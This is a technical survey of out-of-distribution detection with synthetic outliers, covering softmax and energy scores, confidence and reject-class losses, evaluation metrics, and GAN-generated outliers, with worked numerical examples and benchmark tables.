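# Synthetic outliers for out-of-distribution detection: how they are generated, and how far they can be inspected and trusted

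## Why classifiers are trained on artificial outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that a machine-learning model receives in use but that its training data did not cover. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. In most of the research, an OOD input is one that belongs to none of the classes. Synthetic outliers are artificial samples that stand in for OOD inputs during training, so that the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions when no class is correct.

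Two examples will recur. The first is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it may receive a photograph of an apple, which fits none of these classes. The second comes from *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019). A user asks a phone's voice assistant to turn on the Bluetooth, not knowing that the phone has no Bluetooth module. The assistant's classifier sorts requests into intents, the kinds of request that the system supports. A request that fits none of them, like this one, is called an unknown intent.

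### A classifier that cannot abstain

For each of its $K$ classes the last layer of a classifier computes a real number, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are positive and add up to one, so the known classes share out the whole of it and nothing remains for "none of these". The classifier's answer is the class with the largest share. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of −4, −7 and −8 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. An input that produces low logits for every class can therefore still come out as 94% truck. (An extra class for "none of these" is the obvious repair, but it needs training examples too, and where to get them is the whole difficulty.)

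Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The winning digit received a probability of 91% on average. As a statement of confidence that is absurd. But real digits tended to score higher still, and this is enough for a detector. Take the largest softmax probability as a detection score,

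$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = \max_k p_k(x),$$

choose a threshold $t$, accept the input if its score is at least $t$ and reject it otherwise. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

The baseline can miss the unsupported Bluetooth request, because many supported requests also have the form "turn on … please" and the classifier may therefore give it a high score. The opposite error occurs when a blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog gets a low score, though both animals are on the list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a fundamental flaw, since being uncertain between known classes is different from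 belonging to none of them. They also argue that training on outliers does not remove this mismatch. That is a reason to expect some errors to remain with every method of this kind, though the measured gains from training on outliers are often large.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that a detector gives these scores to five known objects and five unknown ones:

| Input | Scores |
|---|---|
| Known (ID) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.62 |
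| Unknown (OOD) | 0.95, 0.71, 0.58, 0.45, 0.40 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so we can calculate it for a small set by counting pairs. The example has 25 pairs of a known and an unknown object. The unknown object at 0.95 wrongly scores higher than three known ones (0.93, 0.88 and 0.62), and the unknown object at 0.71 scores higher than the known one at 0.62. The other 21 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

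FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a single threshold, where the detector recovers 95% of the positive class. This rate is the share of the negative class misclassified as positive. With five inputs of each kind, recovering 95% means recovering all five. If OOD is the positive class, the detector must reject every input scoring 0.95 or lower to catch the unknown object at 0.95. It then also rejects three of the five known objects, so FPR95 is 60%. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept every input scoring 0.62 or higher to keep the known object at 0.62. It then also accepts two of the five unknown objects, so FPR95 is 40%. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is the AUROC, which, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, does not change when the classes swap roles.

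Papers differ on whether FPR95 treats ID or OOD as the positive class. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that the two conventions produce different metrics and that some authors never state which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that researchers cite one another's results while switching between the two without comment. The convention is still not settled. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive, while the most widely used benchmark treats OOD as positive. Any FPR95 figure therefore needs to be reported with its positive class. Some authors instead report the true-negative rate at 95% true positives, which is 100% minus FPR95.

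An engineer can't choose a threshold from either metric. Benchmarks usually set a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which nobody can do in deployment. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ODIN, a detector that refines the softmax score, and fixed one threshold so that it rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a set of house-number images. Its AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%, which most readers would consider good.

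### Near and far

The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a dataset near-OOD if only its content differs from the ID data, and far-OOD if the visual domain obviously differs too. In the revised benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes. One of these is apples, which CIFAR-10 lacks, but an apple is still a centred object in a colour photograph, like the images in CIFAR-10. The far-OOD sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes make similarity of meaning hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) still uses this split.

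Near inputs are usually harder to detect than far ones. On the full ImageNet benchmark, the softmax baseline reaches an AUROC of 85.2% on far sets and 76.0% on near ones. On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, with 77.8% on far sets and 80.3% on near ones. *RankOOD* (2025) lists the baseline's FPR95 on near sets as 48% for CIFAR-10 and about 55% for both CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet. The AUROC values listed with these figures match those of Zhang and colleagues, who count OOD as positive, so presumably the baseline wrongly flags roughly half of the known objects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

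The Bluetooth request is an example of a near outlier in dialogue. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test with 150 supported intents from ten domains, plus requests that match none of them. The classifiers they tried classified the supported requests well but were poor at identifying the rest. Much of the image literature has tested on far outliers instead. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticizes the usual CIFAR tests for this, and argues that near-OOD classes matter more for safety-critical systems.

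### Real outliers, and what they cannot cover

The direct remedy would be to train the classifier on the OOD inputs it will meet, but nobody has them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that there is usually no prior knowledge of which OOD inputs will arrive, and that the space of possible ones is too large to sample. For dialogue systems, Zheng and colleagues add that it is expensive to collect and label requests while users' habits keep changing.

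Outlier exposure trains a classifier on substitute outliers taken from an existing dataset. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a large collection of images or text, removed what overlapped with the test data, and fine-tuned the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on the remaining samples. For CIFAR-10, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of web images. Averaged over many kinds of test outlier, FPR95 (OOD positive) fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis.

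The choice of outlier collection matters, however. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as its only outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, its detection rate rose from 13.7% to 99.8% for house numbers but fell from 14.0% to 10.5% for indoor and outdoor scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the variety of a collection mattered more than its size. They found that text outliers had to be preprocessed to bring them close to the ID data, because otherwise the network could recognize them by a superficial cue.

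Zhang and colleagues later retested outlier exposure with training outliers whose categories did not overlap with those of the test sets. Their AUROC figures, in percent, are less uniformly favourable:

| ID dataset | Baseline, near | With outlier exposure, near | Baseline, far | With outlier exposure, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
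| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Zhang and colleagues offered no outlier collection for the full ImageNet because images that overlap with none of the test sets are hard to find. Overlap is a serious fault because a detector tested on the same categories as its training outliers is only recognising things it has already seen. They admit that the first version of their benchmark had this defect.

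Generating outliers could avoid the search, because a generator can start from the ID data alone. It can also target the region where outliers improve the classifier most. Lee and colleagues illustrated the benefit of targeting with two classes of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 training outliers over a square of side 100, the classifier remained overconfident in empty regions close to the data. When they drew the same number from a square of side 40 around the data, it was confident only where the labelled points lay, and unsure across the rest of the large square.

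Early results with generated outliers were disappointing. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the public code of Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the generated outliers raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then lowered FPR95 to 11.8%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the generator, since Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs for each test set and Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings. Still, it suggests that the case for generating outliers is strongest when no suitable collection of real ones exists, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the same view.

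### The parts of a generator

An encoder is a network that maps an input to a list of numbers, usually much shorter than the input. Michelucci (2022) writes this list as a vector $\mathbf{h} \in \mathbb{R}^q$ in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*. The voice assistant's encoder takes the words of a request and returns one such vector.

A decoder does the reverse of an encoder, turning a vector into an image or a sentence. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the encoder's input as the decoder's output. After training, the decoder can generate new samples from vectors that no encoder produced.

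These vectors lie in the latent space, which is continuous, so a vector can be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Sentences can't be changed this way, since there is nothing halfway between "Bluetooth" and "flashlight". Methods that adjust a sample little by little can therefore work on the latent vector, which the decoder then turns into words. Some points may not decode to anything sensible. Zheng and colleagues add random noise to the vectors during training so that neighbouring points decode to similar requests.

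A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposed aims. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given sample is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, likens them to counterfeiters and police. In the form that Lee and colleagues start from, the objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right],$$

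where $x$ is a real sample. The discriminator raises this quantity by telling real from generated, and the generator lowers it by producing samples that pass for real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats the process as a game, since each side's cost depends on parameters that only the other side controls. A GAN that succeeds completely produces more ID data, which is useless as a source of outliers, so every method that makes outliers this way has to alter the objective or interrupt the imitation.

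### Usefulness and legibility

Researchers can measure whether a generated outlier improves the detector by training with and without it and comparing AUROC and FPR95 on OOD data not used in training. Whether a person can tell what the outlier represents is a separate question, because an outlier can be recognisable without being useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with visible noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, state that their GAN need not produce explicit samples as long as the classifier benefits. An outlier that exists only as a vector in a latent space has no appearance until a decoder gives it one.

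Being able to read a synthetic outlier matters most when its label is wrong. Suppose a generator produces "turn on the flashlight" as an outlier for a phone that has a flashlight. Training on that sentence makes the classifier less confident about a request it should accept. Someone who knows the phone can read the sentence and remove it before training. A later drop in the detector's scores would not show which sample caused it.

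## How a classifier learns from outliers

A classifier's usual training loss compares its predicted probabilities with the correct class. An outlier has no correct class, so training on outliers, whatever their source, needs an extra loss term that sets a target for them. Common targets are an even spread of probability over the known classes, an additional class for outliers, and a high value of a quantity called the energy.

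### The confidence loss

For a known input the usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is 0.11 if the correct class receives a probability of 0.9, and it grows as that probability falls. Lee and colleagues add a penalty on outliers and call the total the confidence loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x)\right)\right]$$

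Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/K$, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the outliers count. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}$$

Suppose a three-class classifier receives an outlier and predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The penalty is the average of log((1/3)/p) over the three classes, where p is the predicted probability of each class. The three logarithms are −0.99, 1.90 and 1.90, so the penalty is 0.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A prediction of one third for each class would make the penalty zero.

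Hendrycks and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is the same divergence plus $\log K$. This raises the loss in the example from 0.93 to 2.03. But adding a constant doesn't change the gradients, so the network trains identically with either version.

Entropy regularisation also encourages a flat prediction, but it measures flatness by entropy. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is about 0.39 nats in the example, and its maximum for three classes is $\log 3 = 1.10$, reached when all three are equally likely. Training can penalise the shortfall $\log K - H(p)$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$, the same divergence as before with its arguments swapped. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) uses this version in its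 objective, but switches back to $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p)$ when updating the classifier because it gives stronger gradients.

The confidence loss has a larger gradient on the winning logit than the entropy version. If $p_1$ is the winning probability, the gradient is $p_1 - 1/K$ for the confidence loss and $p_1(\log p_1 + H)$ for the entropy version. In the example, these are 0.57 and 0.26. For a more confident mistake, (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), they are 0.66 and 0.014, so the entropy penalty has almost no effect on the outliers where the classifier is most overconfident.

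Lee and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ by trying values from 0 to 2 and picking the best using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which nobody has in deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues used validation outliers to settle on 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values that barely affected classification accuracy. Lee and colleagues also worried that the penalty might interfere with classification, but in their CIFAR-10 test with house numbers as outliers, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 80.6%.

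What would a perfectly trained network predict? Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the answer. Write $p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$ for the probability that an input $x$ came from the ID data and not from the training outliers. The prediction that minimises the expected confidence loss is

$$p^*_k(x) = p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)\;p(k\,|\,x,\text{ID}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)}{K},$$

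a blend of the ordinary classifier's prediction and a flat one.

This formula illustrates the objection of Li and colleagues that uncertainty between classes differs from belonging to none of them. Take a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. A blurred photograph is certainly ID but is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, so its largest probability is 0.5. Another picture has only a 30% chance of being ID, but if it is ID, it certainly shows a truck. Its largest probability is 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53. The softmax score therefore rates the probable outlier as more likely to be ID than the blurred photograph, and more training can't fix this because both predictions are already ideal.

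### A reject class

The alternative is to give the classifier an extra output, numbered $K+1$, and to treat it as the correct class for every outlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\log p_{K+1}(x)\right]$$

The natural detection score is $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$. For the ideal classifier this equals $p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$, so it correctly ranks the blurred pet, which scores 1, above the doubtful truck, which scores 0.3. But $p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$ is defined relative to the *training* outliers, so the score may not be optimal if the outliers in deployment look different.

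Bitterwolf and colleagues also consider the largest probability that the same network assigns to any of the $K$ known classes. Ideally, this score equals $p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$ times the ordinary classifier's confidence. It still ranks the two pictures correctly, at 0.5 and 0.3, and depends less on the choice of training outliers. They recommend it as the safest option when nobody knows what future outliers will look like.

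*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, reports that adding a reject class to an already fine-tuned model disrupts the features it has learned. Its reject-class model therefore starts again from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Outlier exposure can instead fine-tune the existing classifier without changing its set of outputs.

### A loss on the energy

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is why logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of −4, −7 and −8. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score inputs with a quantity that keeps this information, the energy:

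$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The two sets of logits have energies of −4.07 and 3.93. Low energy indicates a familiar input. In an example from a real network, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The energy works as a score for any finished classifier. On CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax score with it lowered FPR95 (ID positive) from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six test sets. Liu and colleagues then use outliers to widen the gap, by adding the following term to the cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1:

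$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\right]$$

A known input costs nothing once its energy is below $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier costs nothing once its energy is above the higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −23 and −5, for instance, the house number at −7.11 incurs a penalty of 2.11², about 4.5, and the photograph at −11.19 incurs 11.81², about 139. (Both margins are among the values that Liu and colleagues tried, though their text appears to list the candidates for the two the wrong way round.)

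The network can meet both targets without altering any class probability, because adding the same amount to every logit shifts the energy and leaves the softmax unchanged. In the ideal solution that Bitterwolf and colleagues derive, the class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier, and the energy is

$$E^*(x) = p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)\,m_{\text{in}} + \left(1 - p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)\right)m_{\text{out}}.$$

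Ranking inputs by this energy gives the same order as ranking them by $p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$. Ideally, then, the energy loss and the reject-class output produce the same detector and depend on the training outliers in the same way.

Later work has mostly changed the form of the penalty rather than the idea behind it. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* describes a version without margins, in which a learned function converts the energy into a logit for whether the input is in-distribution. Binary cross-entropy then compares the resulting probability with 1 for known samples and 0 for outliers. The outliers are points sampled in the feature space rather than images, which is possible because the last layer can compute logits, and hence an energy, from any feature vector.

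*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which deals with laser scans, also drops the fixed margins. It adds logits for outliers and trains on a relative energy gap, so a shift common to all the logits no longer matters. Liu and colleagues had tried a single margin on the difference between known and outlier energies, but the energies did not stabilize during training.

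### Confidence far from the data

These losses constrain the network's output only at the training samples. Everywhere else the network extrapolates, and researchers disagree about how far from an outlier its effect extends.

Lee and colleagues hoped that low confidence around the edge of the data would spread to everything beyond it. Their evidence is the test with points in a plane, which used a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units. In that test, 100 outliers were enough when they were placed in the square $[-20, 20]^2$ around the data, but not when they were spread over $[-50, 50]^2$. Density explains part of the difference, since the small square has one outlier per 16 square units and the large one has one per 100. Lee and colleagues expect that enough outliers over the large square would work equally well, but the space of images could require an enormous number.

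In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) reply that such spreading is unlikely in a ReLU network, the type that Lee and colleagues used. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Some of these regions extend to infinity.

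Start from an input $x$ and move away from the origin through the points $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing. Eventually the path enters one of the infinite regions and stays there. From then on,

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. If one class $k^*$ has the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, its lead over every other logit grows without limit, and therefore

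$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{z_{k^*}(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

Vernekar and colleagues take this limit from earlier work by Hein and colleagues. The slopes need not differ by much. Suppose two classes are exactly tied at the edge of the data, and from there one logit rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the other by 0.2. The winning probability is 50% at the edge, 73% after 10 units and 99.3% after 50. It stays away from 100% only if the steepest classes have exactly the same slope, and nothing in the confidence loss enforces this far from the data.

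The energy can also fail here, because it is roughly minus the largest logit. If any logit keeps rising along the path, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more like in-distribution data.

Vernekar and colleagues tested the argument with two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and a network like that of Lee and colleagues. They trained on outliers close to the clusters and tested over the square $[-50, 50]^2$. The confidence loss produced highly confident predictions for many points far from the data, while a classifier with a reject class assigned the test outliers to that class. Sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, gave similar but less extreme results. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

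This seems to contradict the hopeful result with the smaller square, perhaps because the outliers were placed differently. Lee and colleagues filled a square around the data, while Vernekar and colleagues kept their outliers close to the boundary of the data. If that explains the difference, the spreading effect is real but depends on where the outliers are placed.

A reject class should do better because some class must have the steepest logit in each infinite region, and if outliers surround the data, the reject class may have the steepest logit in all of them. The runaway confidence then leads to rejection, as intended. Vernekar and colleagues say they can't guarantee this outcome, which depends on how completely the outliers follow the boundary. They found that a GAN trained jointly with the classifier left parts of the boundary uncovered even in two dimensions.

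It is also unclear how much of this applies to images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can move an image to infinity, and Vernekar and colleagues concede that the limit does not apply directly. They argue only that one logit may still exceed the others by enough somewhere within that range. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues found that giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection on the hardest anomalies but made it slightly worse on noise and other inputs without plausible local detail. A network trained only on near outliers does not seem to learn everything it needs to detect far ones.

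### House numbers as the only outliers

Outliers can also fail by covering only one kind of unknown input. This happened when Lee and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with only house numbers as outliers, once with the confidence loss and once with a reject class. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs detected at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

| Test outliers | No outliers in training | Confidence loss | Reject class |
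|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Small object photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 13.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 14.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

(The text that accompanies the reject-class test names SVHN as the known data, but the figures match the CIFAR-10 classifier.)

The detector became slightly worse at rejecting photographs of unknown objects, but someone who tested it only on house numbers, as in the first row, would conclude that it was nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since house numbers do not represent the other test sets. In terms of the ideal solutions, the network has learned to estimate whether an image is from CIFAR-10 or is a house number, so it may not reject a photograph of a bedroom, which is clearly not a house number.

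The exact size of the drops on the unseen sets is not very informative, because the network's scores were very low to begin with. It classified only about 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 39.6%, worse than guessing, even before it saw any outliers. A second architecture, AlexNet, also did not improve on the unseen sets.

Exchanging the roles gives a very different result. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers improved from 47.4% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, scenes and noise, none of which it had seen, it improved from between 46% and 56% to 100%. Photographs of ten kinds of object vary far more than pictures of digits, and digits are probably easier to separate from everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of variety more directly by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from a growing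 number of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of detection quality, rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with thirty, but only to 85.3% with fifty.

Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the reject class did badly for Lee and colleagues because the generated outliers covered the boundary poorly. That can't be the literal explanation for the zeros in the reject-class column, because the outliers in this test were real images. But their point about poor coverage still applies, since house numbers come nowhere near surrounding the CIFAR-10 classes. Lee and colleagues themselves blame overfitting to the training outliers.

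### How much the choice of loss matters

Hendrycks and colleagues found that reject classes worked less well than flat targets. Liu and colleagues then reported that the energy loss clearly outperformed flat targets when both were used for fine-tuning with the same outliers and settings. The FPR95 (ID positive) was 3.3% with the energy loss and 8.5% with flat targets on CIFAR-10, and 47.6% and 58.1% respectively on CIFAR-100.

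Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their own comparison, using OpenImages, a large photo collection, as the training outliers. The table shows their FPR95 results in percent, again with ID as the positive class.

| Training and detection score | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
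| Confidence loss, softmax score | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Reject class, $1 - p_{K+1}$ | 18.8 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
| Reject class, largest known-class probability | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |
| Energy loss, energy score | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |

Averaged over the test sets, the choice of loss hardly matters, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that no method is best throughout. The energy loss no longer shows an advantage, although the comparison is imperfect because they fine-tuned that model for ten epochs from a finished classifier instead of training it from scratch. The averages also overstate how well every method works, because they include two kinds of artificial noise and a set of classroom scenes, and all four detectors trained on outliers reject almost all of these.

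The results in the near-OOD columns are weaker. When CIFAR-100 images are given to the CIFAR-10 classifier, the reject-class output and the energy both do worse than a classifier trained without outliers, and in the opposite direction every method does worse. A likely reason is that the two CIFAR sets resemble each other much more than either resembles OpenImages, so an estimate of $p(\text{ID}\,|\,x)$ is high for the near outliers too. Scores that also use the classifier's confidence suffer less. Zhang and colleagues found near-OOD gains from outlier exposure on both CIFAR sets using other training outliers, which suggests that the choice of outliers matters more than the loss.

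Outliers affect the hidden layers as well as the outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with two sets of outputs, an ordinary classifier and a discriminator between ID data and outliers. The loss did not require the classifier to be unsure about outliers. The FPR95 of its softmax score still fell from 53.0% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10, because the two tasks shared all the earlier layers. On CIFAR-100, it stayed at about 67%.

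According to the analysis in *AOE* (2026), uniform labels on outliers shrink the differences between the classes, which limits the margin between ID and OOD scores. The paper instead proposes labels softened by a temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. For example, dividing logits of 4, 1 and 0 by 4 lowers the largest probability from 0.94 to 0.54. The prediction becomes uniform only at an infinite temperature. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, the best finite temperature shrinks the differences less than uniform labels do. Softened labels may well preserve some of the margin, but they can't make the outliers more varied, so the house-number classifier would still have seen only house numbers as outliers.

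## Generating outlier images with adversarial networks

Lee and colleagues use the classifier to make a GAN produce outliers instead of more known data. Training rewards the generator for images that pass as real but that the classifier cannot confidently assign to a class. The classifier then trains on these images as outliers.

### The joint objective

The generator $G$, the discriminator $D$ and the classifier share one objective with three parts:

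$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(G(z))\right)\right]}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]}_{\text{imitation}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The classification and uncertainty parts together are the confidence loss, with generated images as the outliers. The imitation part is the ordinary GAN objective. Training cycles through three updates, each on a small batch of images:

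1. The discriminator's weights change to raise the imitation part, so that it separates real images from generated ones better.
2. The generator's weights change to lower $\log(1-D(G(z))) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(G(z)))$, so that its images look more real and make the classifier less certain.
3. The classifier's weights change to lower the classification loss on known images and the same KL penalty on generated ones.

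Lee and colleagues state that this procedure must converge because it steadily lowers the objective, but this can't be right as stated because the first update raises the objective. GANs are also known to be unstable to train.

### Where the two pulls balance

The imitation part pulls generated images towards the known data, because the discriminator easily rejects images that look nothing like the known ones. The uncertainty part pushes generated images away from wherever the classifier is confident. If the classifier is confident exactly where known images are common, the two effects should balance at the edge of the data, where known images become rare.

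Lee and colleagues make this argument in words, but the balance has a simple form if we hold the classifier fixed and assume a perfect discriminator. Write $k(x)$ for the KL penalty at an image $x$. Setting the derivative of the generator's loss to zero gives its ideal density wherever known data occur:

$$p_G(x) = p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{1-w(x)}, \qquad w(x) = c\,e^{-\beta k(x)}$$

The constant $c$ makes the density integrate to one. The ideal generator thus reproduces the known data but over-represents images with a small penalty.

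Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs predicts 99% and 1% for ordinary pictures, which make up 95% of the data, and 60% and 40% for the unusual remainder. The penalties are 1.61 and 0.02 nats, respectively. With $\beta = 1$, unusual pictures make up 78% of the ideal generator's output. With $\beta = 0.1$, they make up only 7%, so the generator mostly copies the data.

The example also exposes a weakness. The generated "outliers" are rare cats and dogs, so training the classifier to be unsure about them contaminates the outlier data with in-distribution images. Real networks don't reach this ideal, but they show a similar problem. When Lee and colleagues trained their generator on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its images looked less like digits than those of an ordinary GAN, but some still looked like new digits.

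Another difficulty is that the generator and the classifier both minimise the uncertainty part of the loss. This pushes the generator towards images on which the classifier is already uncertain, and training on these images changes the classifier little. The uncertainty part's gradient on the winning logit is 0.49 when the prediction is 99% and 1%, but only 0.10 when it is 60% and 40%. Most of the useful training signal therefore has to come from images that the imitation part keeps close to the data, where the classifier is still too confident.

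### Results on photographs and house numbers

The table gives the percentage of unknown images that the softmax score rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. The real outliers were house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number classifier, so the table omits each classifier's test result on those images.

| Known images | Unknown images | No outliers | Real outliers | Joint training | Joint training, pull-away term |
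|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 13.7 | – | 25.4 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | – | 90.1 | 92.3 |
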